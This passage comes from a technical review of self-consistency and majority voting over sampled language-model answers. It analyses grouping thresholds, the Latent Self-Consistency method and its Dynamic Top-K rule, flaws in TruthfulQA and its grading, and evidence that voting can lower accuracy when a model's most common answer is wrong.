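None of these measures shows whether the program found the right winner. Splitting the 90 answers leaves the most common meaning in first place, but moving a single answer can change the winner when two groups are nearly equal. Researchers tuning a cut-off for self-consistency should count how often the chosen answer belongs to the annotator's largest group, a figure the study doesn't report.

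The study also has only one annotator, so we don't know how closely two people would agree. Its questions need only a few words in reply, and the best radius for these answers may not suit explanations, since two explanations can agree on one claim and differ on another.

The figures for questions with only one meaning are harder to interpret. All the answers to such a question belong together, and a wider radius can only join more of them, so it shouldn't reduce agreement. But pairwise agreement falls from 0.80 at a radius of 0.10 to 0.76 at 0.15. The column may be mislabelled, in which case the classifier's apparent advantage over the language model on these questions is also uncertain.

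### Human checks on longer answers

Human checks on longer answers mostly cover pairs rather than complete groupings. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tested entailment models on 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. Three annotators judged whether each pair showed entailment, and the majority decided. Agreement between any two annotators ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

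The best classifier, a version of DeBERTa for longer texts, matched the majority on 78.1% of the 55 pairs, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4o, a difference of only three pairs. Two other classifiers scored 52.7%, the same as a program that rejected every pair, since 29 pairs showed no entailment. Tan and colleagues then used the best classifier for grouping. Its score may be slightly too high, because they chose it using the same pairs that they report. At 78% accuracy, a program that compared all 45 pairs among ten answers would make about ten mistakes on average.

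A larger set of labelled pairs comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. They report 79% accuracy on the 100 test pairs in their main text but 71% in their appendix, apparently after choosing a cut-off for the classifier's confidence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* retrained a classifier on the same data and reports 78% accuracy, higher than GPT-4o or o1-mini. With 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so these tests can't show whether small differences between classifiers or cut-offs are real.

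*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) checked groups as well as pairs, although the groups contained individual claims, not whole answers. Two annotators rated each group's cohesion, or how well its claims belonged together, from 1 to 5. They also judged whether the program had left out any similar claims. These questions can detect both merge and split errors. A language model then rated a much larger sample, and its cohesion ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.68. When the researchers grouped claims with DBSCAN using similarity alone, cohesion fell to 3.48. Their definition of cohesion was loose, since the claims in a group only had to share one piece of information. A chameleon answer naming all three reasons would therefore fit with any of the others.

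### Groups that the sample misses

Even a perfect cut-off can only group the answers in the sample, and a small sample may miss some meanings entirely. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* illustrates this with a Zipf distribution, in which the most common meaning is twice as likely as the second, three times as likely as the third, and so on. With |*S*| possible meanings, the probability of the one ranked *r* is

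$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H_{|S|}}, \qquad H_{|S|} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{|S|}$$

With five meanings, the probabilities are about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%. The chance that ten answers all miss a given meaning is (1 − *p*ᵣ)¹⁰, which is 40% for the rarest. Adding these chances over all five meanings gives an average of 1.01 missed meanings, compared with 0.52 when there are four. With ten answers and more than four meanings, we should expect to miss at least one on average.

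The missed meanings are usually rare, so they seldom affect which group is largest. But missing them makes the model look more certain than it is. The same problem arises when ecologists estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, and the paper borrows a method from them. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of groups seen only once, since many such groups suggest that there are more to find. For *n* answers in *k* groups, of which *f*₁ have a single member, it is

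$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Suppose ten answers form groups of four, three, one, one and one. Then *n* = 10, *k* = 5 and *f*₁ = 3, and the estimate is 50/7, or about 7.1 meanings. Such estimates are often too low. The formula treats the total probability of the meanings seen so far as the fraction of all meanings that have been seen, which is correct only if all meanings are equally common.

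Split errors push the estimate up by creating false groups with one member. The following table starts from the same ten answers:

| Groups found | Groups (*k*) | Single-member groups (*f*₁) | Estimated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 5 | 3 | 7.1 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 (one answer split off) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (two answers split off) | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Ten groups of one | 10 | 10 | Undefined |

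Two split errors double the estimate. Wordy refusals, which caused most of the grouping errors in checks on short answers, could easily double it this way.

The paper's estimator combines the Good–Turing estimate with a second one based on entailment probabilities, and uses only the second when every answer is in its own group. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, this correction brought the semantic entropy computed from ten answers closer to the value computed from 100. But both values used the same kind of grouping, so the test can't show whether the groups reflect real differences in meaning. The paper acknowledges that splitting answers into too many groups could make the final estimate too high.

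Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, propose an alternative that uses all the group sizes, not just the number of single-member groups. It still takes the groups as given, so split errors would affect it too.

### How large must the largest group be?

Even a group with one member can be the largest, so a program that can abstain needs a minimum group size. *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) avoids a fixed minimum by using the size of an answer's group to estimate confidence. It also tests the number of different answers as a measure of confidence, but notes that this works poorly when the question offers only a few options.

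To turn confidence into a decision, we need the costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and an abstention costs *a*. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, giving it is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is then better than abstaining only if *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds 80%. If abstaining loses 1 point, for example because a person then has to answer, *p* only has to exceed 60%. An answer's share of the samples may differ from *p*, so to find the right minimum share, we need to test how often the largest group is correct at each share on questions with known answers.

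For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the largest group holds at least half the answers on 60 of 100 questions and is right on 54 of them. On the other 40 questions, it is right on 18. Abstaining on those 40 prevents 22 wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the rule raises the total score by 4. If each abstention instead scores −0.5, the 40 abstentions score −20, whereas answering would have scored −4, so the rule lowers the total by 16.

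A minimum share is also reliable only when there are enough answers. Suppose the rule requires at least half. With ten answers, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time will still meet the cut-off in 37% of samples, while one that it gives 60% of the time will miss it in 17%. With 100 answers, these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

A group of two is especially weak evidence. If a model chose at random among 20 equally likely meanings, at least two of its ten answers would match 93% of the time. False matches from the comparison rule would make such groups even more common.

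Grouping errors can also move a group above or below the minimum share. If six of ten answers agree but the program splits them into four and two, a rule requiring half will abstain unnecessarily. If it merges two groups of three, the rule will accept a consensus that doesn't exist. Scores that combine group membership with similarity have the same weakness. Joo and Cho measure confidence by dividing the total similarity between answers in the same group by the total for all pairs. Ten nearly identical answers in one group score 1, but if the program splits them into two groups of five, only 20 of the 45 pairs are within a group and the score falls to about 0.44. We therefore need to test the minimum share again after changing the cut-off for joining answers.

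No single cut-off works well when a question has many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues show five GPT-4o responses to "Name one person who won the Fields Medal" (a leading mathematics prize). Four named Maryam Mirzakhani and one named Terence Tao. Eight people answering the same question gave seven different names, all correct. A rule requiring half the answers to agree would accept GPT-4o's most common answer but abstain on the human answers.

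## What happened when majority detection was tested on TruthfulQA?

A fixed cut-off that works for one question can fail for another. A program could instead use the similarities between each question's answers to find the edge of the largest group. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested such a rule on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that includes the chameleon question. With 20 sampled answers, the rule picked an answer from the largest group less often than a simpler version of the method that didn't look for an edge.

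### TruthfulQA and its reputation in 2026

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed the questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are misconceptions that a model repeats because it learned to imitate human text. For instance, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly across several random samples, which left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. TruthfulQA is hard for any method that relies on agreement, because a shared misconception may be the most common sampled answer.

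In the free-form version of TruthfulQA, the model writes a sentence, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" is truthful by this standard, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative. In the usual multiple-choice version, MC1, one option is correct and four or five are wrong.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) calls TruthfulQA the de facto benchmark for whether models repeat common falsehoods, but researchers have found faults in both versions. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators warn that several wrong options in MC1 may be paraphrases of one another, so a model can improve its chances by choosing the odd one out. They released a version with only two options per question. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not exploited the flaw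 much.

In the two-option version, surface features of the answers also help predict which one is correct. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations, and it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. They then released a subset of 476 questions on which these features barely help.

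The free-form version has no options to exploit, but its answers have to be graded. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the model behind the original automatic grader is no longer available, and some reference answers are inaccurate, outdated or ambiguous. For example, the reference answer to "What does 'WIKI' stand for?" is that it doesn't stand for anything. An answer that traces the word to the Hawaiian "wikiwiki" explains it correctly but doesn't match this reference.

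*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports evidence of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the benchmark in training. Memorised answers would make a model's samples agree more. Researchers still use the free-form version. For example, *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting invented facts, accepts an answer if it matches any of the correct reference answers and none of the incorrect ones.

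### Summary tokens

Oh and Lee call their method Latent Self-Consistency. It compares answers using six summary tokens, which are artificial tokens that the program adds to the end of each answer:

1. The model samples several answers to a question, usually ten.
2. The program adds the summary tokens to each answer, and the model processes them. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers that reflects the text before it. The program averages the six lists to get one embedding per answer.
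3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings and chooses the answer with the highest overall score.

The program stores the model's calculations from writing each answer, so the model only has to process the six new tokens. This added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency, which puts all the answers in a new prompt for the model to choose from.

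Training changes only the summary tokens, which means adjusting 24,576 numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters. The training data are groups of about ten answers to the same question, with each answer labeled by the conclusion it reaches. There were 2,670 groups for the Llama models and 1,520 for Qwen.

Half of the data came from short-answer questions in GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA, and the other half from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For each MMLU question, a model explained its choice without mentioning the option letters, then gave the letter in a closing sentence. Oh and Lee used the letter as the label and deleted that sentence, which left a longer explanation with a known conclusion.

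The training pulls together the embeddings of answers with the same label and pushes the others apart, a technique called contrastive learning. For *N* answers with embeddings *z*₁ to *z*_N, all scaled to length 1, it minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|I_i^+|}\sum_{j\in I_i^+}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/0.07)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/0.07)}$$

Here *I*ᵢ⁺ is the set of other answers with the same label as answer *i*. If an answer has a similarity of 0.80 to one matching answer and 0.70 to one that doesn't match, it contributes 0.21 to the loss before averaging. If the second similarity were 0.45, the answer would contribute only 0.007, and training would barely change the tokens.

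The labels record which conclusion an answer reaches, not whether it is correct. Training therefore pushes apart wrong answers that reach different conclusions, which Hoche and colleagues' encoder never learned to do. But each training answer has only one conclusion, so training doesn't teach the tokens how to treat answers that share some reasons and differ on others.

In an extended version of the paper, Oh and Lee (2025) examined which words the model would predict at each summary token. For the chameleon question, they used an answer that named camouflage, communication and temperature regulation. At the third token, the model gave "cam" a probability of 99.6%, and at each of the last three it gave at least 88% to "reg", presumably the start of "regulation". "Communication" never got more than 7.3%. The embedding contains more information than these predictions, so it may still represent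 communication, but the three reasons probably don't count equally when the program compares two answers.

### How the method chooses an answer

The simplest way to choose would be to take the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. That can favour an answer that lies between two groups and belongs to neither. The basic version of Latent Self-Consistency reduces this problem by giving extra weight to high similarities. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers *i* and *j*, the score of answer *i* is

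$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

Suppose there are five answers. One has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other four, while another has similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the formula gives the first a score of 2.72 and the second a score of 3.64. The program ranks the second answer higher because two of the others are very similar to it.

The basic version doesn't decide where the largest group ends, since every answer contributes to the score. An optional addition, Dynamic Top-K, does. It first calculates each answer's average similarity to its *K* nearest neighbours, for every possible *K*, and records the highest average that any answer achieves:

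$$w_{\max}^{(K)} = \max_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_{i,\sigma_i(j)}$$

The symbol *σ*ᵢ(*j*) stands for the *j*th nearest neighbour of answer *i*. As *K* grows, this average falls, because the program has to include less similar answers. Dynamic Top-K finds the biggest single drop and closes the group just before it:

$$K^* = \arg\max_K\left(w_{\max}^{(K-1)} - w_{\max}^{(K)}\right) - 1$$

Finally, it returns the answer with the highest average similarity to its *K*\* nearest neighbours.

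To see how the rule works when the boundary is clear, suppose the same one of six answers has the highest average for every *K*. Its similarities to the other five are 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.40.

| Neighbours included (*K*) | Similarity of the newest neighbour | Average similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.920 | |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.903 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.898 | 0.006 |
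| 5 | 0.40 | 0.798 | 0.100 |

The biggest drop comes with the fifth neighbour, so the rule forms the largest group from the leading answer and its first four neighbours.

Now suppose the similarities decline steadily, again with the same answer in the lead throughout:

| Neighbours included (*K*) | Similarity of the newest neighbour | Average similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | |
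| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

All four drops are equal, so noise determines where the group ends. If the second similarity were 0.87 instead of 0.88, the first drop would be the biggest and the group would contain two answers. If the last similarity were 0.75, the last drop would be the biggest and the group would contain five. Answers about chameleons could easily produce this pattern because they can differ by one reason at a time.

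Like the silhouette score, the rule can't detect complete agreement. It always ends the group before a drop, so it leaves out at least one answer even if they all agree.

### More answers made the boundary worse

Oh and Lee compared the two versions with 5, 10 and 20 sampled answers, using two measures for free-form TruthfulQA. The consistency score is the share of questions on which a method picks an answer from the largest group, whether or not that answer is true. The truth score is the share on which the picked answer matches the reference answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, made both judgements.

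| Sampled answers | Consistency, basic version | Consistency, Dynamic Top-K | Truth, basic version | Truth, Dynamic Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.0% | 93.6% | 44.5% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 87.6% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

Dynamic Top-K's consistency score fell from 93.6% to 92.4% and then to 87.6%, while the basic version's stayed near 94%. With 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the first decline could be chance, but the second is probably too large to be. Grouping 20 answers may be harder for GPT-4.1 than grouping ten, but this alone wouldn't explain the result, because it would probably have lowered the basic version's score too.

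On MATH, Dynamic Top-K's accuracy rose from 32.5% with five answers to 36.2% with ten and 38.6% with 20. With 20 answers, it scored slightly higher than the basic version (37.8%) and ordinary voting (38.3%). The paper doesn't name the model used in these tests, and the MATH scores here don't match those of any of the three models in the main results.

Oh and Lee suggest that factual questions produce simple embeddings that stay distinct even when there are many answers. They argue that open-ended answers have more complex embeddings, so the boundary becomes ambiguous and the rule misplaces it. This explanation fits the example of steadily declining similarities, but they did not test it separately. A direct test would compare the size of the group that Dynamic Top-K finds with the size of the real group.

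The formula may also contribute. When the program adds the *K*th neighbour, the drop in the average is

$$w^{(K-1)} - w^{(K)} = \frac{w^{(K-1)} - s_K}{K}$$

where *s*_K is the similarity of the new neighbour and the same answer leads throughout. Because of the division by *K*, the same gap in similarity produces a smaller drop in a larger group.

Suppose seven of ten answers agree. The leading answer has a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest neighbour, 0.85 to the rest of its group and 0.40 to the outsiders. Adding the second neighbour lowers the average similarity by 0.05, and adding the first outsider lowers it by 0.067, so the rule puts the boundary in the right place. If 14 of 20 answers agree, with the same similarities, the first outsider lowers the average by only 0.033. The biggest drop then comes at the second neighbour, so the rule closes the group after two answers.

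The program then chooses from the two answers that are most alike, which may not belong to the largest group. It could choose an answer with an unpopular conclusion because another answer has nearly identical wording and the same conclusion. Sampling more answers creates more chances for such a pair to appear.

This problem should be less serious on MATH if answers with the same conclusion have nearly equal similarities, because there would be no large early drop to cause errors. But for MATH, the test with different numbers of answers reports only accuracy, so we can't tell whether Dynamic Top-K also became worse at finding the largest group there.

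### Better detection, little more truth

The main results use ten answers and cover three models. The other methods are Universal Self-Consistency and Jain and colleagues' weighted word-overlap score. Each cell gives the consistency score, then the truth score.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 73.7% / 39.9% | 73.7% / 43.6% | 77.4% / 48.0% |
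| Weighted word overlap | 77.1% / 42.8% | 74.9% / 44.7% | 80.8% / 48.7% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 81.0% / 44.2% | 76.5% / 43.1% | 86.5% / 50.6% |
| Latent Self-Consistency, basic version | 93.0% / 43.5% | 94.0% / 44.9% | 94.1% / 48.8% |
| Latent Self-Consistency, Dynamic Top-K | 91.9% / 44.4% | 91.8% / 44.6% | 92.3% / 49.3% |

If the largest group holds seven of ten answers, a random choice belongs to it 70% of the time. The high random baselines of 73.7% to 77.4% therefore imply that the largest group held about three quarters of the answers on average.

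Methods can improve only on the remaining quarter. The basic version of Latent Self-Consistency, which uses summary tokens, achieved about 75% of the possible improvement for every model. Word overlap achieved between 5% and 15%, and Universal Self-Consistency between 11% and 40%.

The truth scores were much closer together than the consistency scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, Universal Self-Consistency had a truth score 0.7 points higher than the basic version of Oh and Lee's method, although its consistency score was 12 points lower. For Llama-3.3-70B, its truth score was 1.8 points higher and its consistency score 7.6 points lower. Universal Self-Consistency had a higher truth score than both versions of their method on the 70B model, although Oh and Lee write that their method had the highest truth scores on TruthfulQA.

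They attribute such cases to biases in the other methods' scoring rules, which can favour accurate answers without detecting the majority any better. The prompt for Universal Self-Consistency supports this explanation because it asks for the "most consistent and plausible" answer, so a model may reject a popular answer that it considers false. Universal Self-Consistency didn't help Qwen, whose truth score was 0.5 points lower than with a single random answer.

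Some of the differences may be due to chance. A difference of 0.7 points is about six of the 817 questions. Oh and Lee report standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.6 points across repeated runs on the multiple-choice version, but none for the free-form one.

We can also estimate how much choosing from the largest group helped. For Llama-3.1-8B, the basic version chose from this group on 19.3 more questions per hundred than random choice did, and its truth score was 3.6 points higher. For Qwen, it did so on 20.3 more questions per hundred and scored 1.3 points higher. For the 70B model, it did so on 16.7 more and scored 0.8 points higher. On most of these additional questions, moving from a minority answer to the most common one didn't change the verdict.

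### Do the tokens need training?

Oh and Lee also tried the model's internal state at the ordinary end-of-sequence marker, which a model outputs when it has finished. This requires no training and gave consistency scores of 84% to 90%. The trained tokens did better, but the untrained marker still beat word overlap and Universal Self-Consistency for all three models.

This seems to conflict with the tests by Hoche and colleagues, in which the state at the last token mostly reflected the final words of an answer. The prompts may explain the difference. Oh and Lee told the models to end with their final answer, so the last words usually contained the key information. An explanation that puts its main point first might be harder for the untrained marker.

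The truth scores in this comparison can't be combined with those in the main results, because the grading must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The basic version scores 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B here and 43.5% in the main results, although its consistency score is 93.0% in both. Within this comparison, consistency and truth scores again don't rise together. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding six copies of the ordinary marker gave the lowest consistency score (75.5%) and the highest truth score (78.6%).

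A general sentence encoder also did nearly as well as the summary tokens on truth, scoring 42.7% against 43.5% when Oh and Lee tested it with Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH the gap was much wider, at 43.9% against 52.6%.

### Multiple choice compared with free-form answers

On the multiple-choice version, a program can count the answer letters, so ordinary voting is the baseline. The table shows each method's accuracy on that version, then the truth scores on the free-form version.

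| Model | Choice: one answer | Choice: voting | Choice: basic version | Free-form: one answer | Free-form: basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.6% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

The basic version beat a single answer by 4.9, 2.3 and 1.4 points with multiple choice, but by only 3.6, 1.3 and 0.8 points with free-form answers. Ordinary voting has no free-form result because there are no identical strings to count.

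Grouping sentences doesn't account for the whole difference between the multiple-choice and free-form results. The options give the model information that it doesn't have when it writes freely, and they limit how many different wrong answers it can give. The grading also differs, since a program checks the letter in multiple choice, while GPT-4.1 decides whether a free-form answer matches "the correct answer".

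This is also a stricter test than the one Lin and colleagues designed, which accepts any answer that contains no false claims. "No comment" would pass their test but would usually fail to match a reference answer. If the reference answer is that chameleons change colour to regulate their temperature, an answer about protecting territory could also fail, even though TruthfulQA accepts both. Strict matching probably helps explain why the free-form scores are so low.

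### Calibration

A method is well calibrated if answers with a confidence of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. To measure this, Oh and Lee calculated the expected calibration error. The program sorts the questions into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

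Here *n*_b is the number of questions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Zero is perfect. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include the following:

| Method | TriviaQA | MATH | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 0.044 | 0.076 | 0.137 | Not applicable |
| Weighted word overlap | 0.675 | 0.315 | 0.554 | 0.349 |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 0.052 | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.217 |

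Oh and Lee describe their method as well calibrated on both short and long answers. It was much better than word overlap, but an error of 0.217 means that its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose with confidence on free-form TruthfulQA, so the scores can still help rank answers by reliability, but users shouldn't read them as probabilities.

Perfect grouping wouldn't necessarily solve this. For the same model, the largest group held about 74% of the answers on average, while GPT-4.1 judged only around 44% of the chosen answers to be true. A program that used the group's share as its confidence would therefore have a calibration error of about 0.3, even if it always found the right group.

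### GPT-4.1 as the yardstick

The consistency scores depend on GPT-4.1's judgement of which group was largest. Oh and Lee gave it all the answers to a question and told it to ignore truthfulness, group the answers by the meaning of their conclusions, find the largest group, and check whether the method's chosen answer belonged to it.

If answers shade into one another, GPT-4.1 has the same problem as the methods it is used to evaluate, because it must also determine where one group ends and the next begins. A consistency score of 93% therefore means that a method usually agreed with GPT-4.1, but it may not have found the group that people would consider largest.

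The prompt also showed GPT-4.1 the method's choice before it grouped the answers. This could have led it to build a group around that answer, especially if the answer could have fit in either of two groups. GPT-4.1 also regrouped the answers each time it checked a choice, so two methods could have been judged against different largest groups for the same set of answers. Researchers could avoid both problems by having people group the answers once, before anyone sees which ones the methods chose.

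The answers were also easier to group than most explanations because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences, ending with the final answer, although the chameleon answer that Oh and Lee quote has four sentences. Answers with several paragraphs and no clear conclusion would more often agree only in part, which would make them harder to group for both the summary tokens and GPT-4.1.

All three models in the main results date from 2024 or 2025, and two have only about 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might give the same answer more often, so the choice of method would matter for fewer questions. But it might also write fuller explanations that agree on the main reason and differ in the details, and Dynamic Top-K has the most trouble finding a boundary for answers like these.

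## If the largest group is found correctly, is its answer true?

For Llama-3.1-8B, Oh and Lee's method picked an answer from the largest group on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, but only about 44% of its picks matched the reference answer. A method can score low on truth either because it found the wrong group or because it found the right one and the model's most common answer is false.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, naming one city in six answers and another city in four. In the bottom row of the table, the program wrongly splits the six answers into two groups of three because their wording differs, so the group of four becomes the largest.

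| | The most common answer is true | The most common answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Program finds the largest group | Six say Canberra. The program returns Canberra, which is right. | Six say Sydney. The program returns Sydney, which is wrong. |
| Program finds another group | Six say Canberra, but the program splits them. It returns Sydney, which is wrong. | Six say Sydney, but the program splits them. It returns Canberra, which is right by luck. |

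The truth score marks both Sydney answers as wrong without showing why. It also doesn't show the lucky case, in which better grouping would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

To separate grouping errors from model errors, people could group each question's answers by hand and grade the largest group, whether or not the program chose it. The share of questions on which that group is right is the truth score that perfect grouping would achieve. Comparing the program's picks with the same hand-made groups gives the consistency score. Researchers can also use questions with very short answers, which need almost no grouping, so any remaining errors must come from the model.

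### Polling on yes-or-no questions

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when nothing outside the model can check the answer. The models could answer only yes or no, or true or false, so grouping errors can't explain the results. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

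They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen models. The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the voting results cover four. The table averages the models' accuracy at temperature 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Vote of 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 72.0% | 73.6% |
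| Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training) | 100 | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| Com2Sense (common sense, four models) | 100 | 63.7% | 46.4% |

Voting raised accuracy in eight of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in one. That supports the conclusion that voting brings no consistent gain, although tests with 100 questions or fewer could easily miss a gain of a few points.

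The drop on Com2Sense is suspiciously large. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. Voting could cause this only if the votes won by wrong answers were fairly close, with correct answers making up at least 39% of the samples on those questions. But changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1 reversed only 1.5% of the Com2Sense votes, and close votes should flip more often. The two columns may score the answers differently.

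Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried four other rules. One chose the answer with the highest stated confidence, and two weighted votes by confidence or predicted popularity. The fourth, Surprisingly Popular, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but the voters predicted on average that 92% would. "No" wins because it got 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%. The rule works when a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted.

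None of these rules consistently beat ordinary voting. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues interpret this as a signal that points away from the truth, but the models got only about 20% of these questions right, so reversing almost any rule would score about 80%.

### Shared errors

Samples from one model tend to be right or wrong together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of votes. For *N* samples with correlation *ρ*, it is

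$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The correlations measured in the paper ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, so 25 samples are equivalent to between 1.8 and 1.03 independent votes. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

Different models also share errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. They also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The strings had no correct answer, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason that models agree.

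In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote may have scored lower partly because weaker models counted equally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

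Choosing more diverse models has helped only a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse sets of models gave 0.7 more correct majority answers per 100 TruthfulQA questions than equally capable sets.

Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to count, but every wrong answer falls into one group, which is the worst case for the correct answer. So although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for polling, the results on them don't tell us how often voting would fail on free-form questions, where wrong answers can scatter. This scattering is a better explanation for why voting works in mathematics than theirs, that a verifier filters out wrong answers, because Wang and colleagues got their large gain on arithmetic by counting votes without a verifier.

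### When voting lowers accuracy

Voting amplifies the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose only two answers to a question ever appear, and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A majority vote over three samples is then right 35% of the time, and a vote over 25 only 15%. If the model instead gives the correct answer 60% of the time, those votes are right 65% and 85% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of voting, but this can't hold for questions where the most likely answer is wrong.

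Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how common such questions are among the 198 graduate-level science problems of GPQA Diamond. With 64 samples per problem, voting was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the count includes losses of any size. On a problem that a model answers correctly 5% of the time, voting can lower accuracy by at most five points, while the largest gains on single problems were 66 and 70 points.

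Bahuguna then tested whether agreement could show when to vote. The table groups the problems by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

| Share of samples | Qwen: problems | Qwen: most common answer correct | Llama: problems | Llama: most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

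Qwen's most common answer was more likely to be correct when agreement was high, but it was still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, high agreement made no clear difference. Its accuracy was lower at high agreement, but the top and bottom rows differ by less than two points, and the bottom row has only 35 problems, so the gap may not be the unsolved puzzle Bahuguna treats it as. Llama was also barely better than guessing, so there was little correctness to predict.

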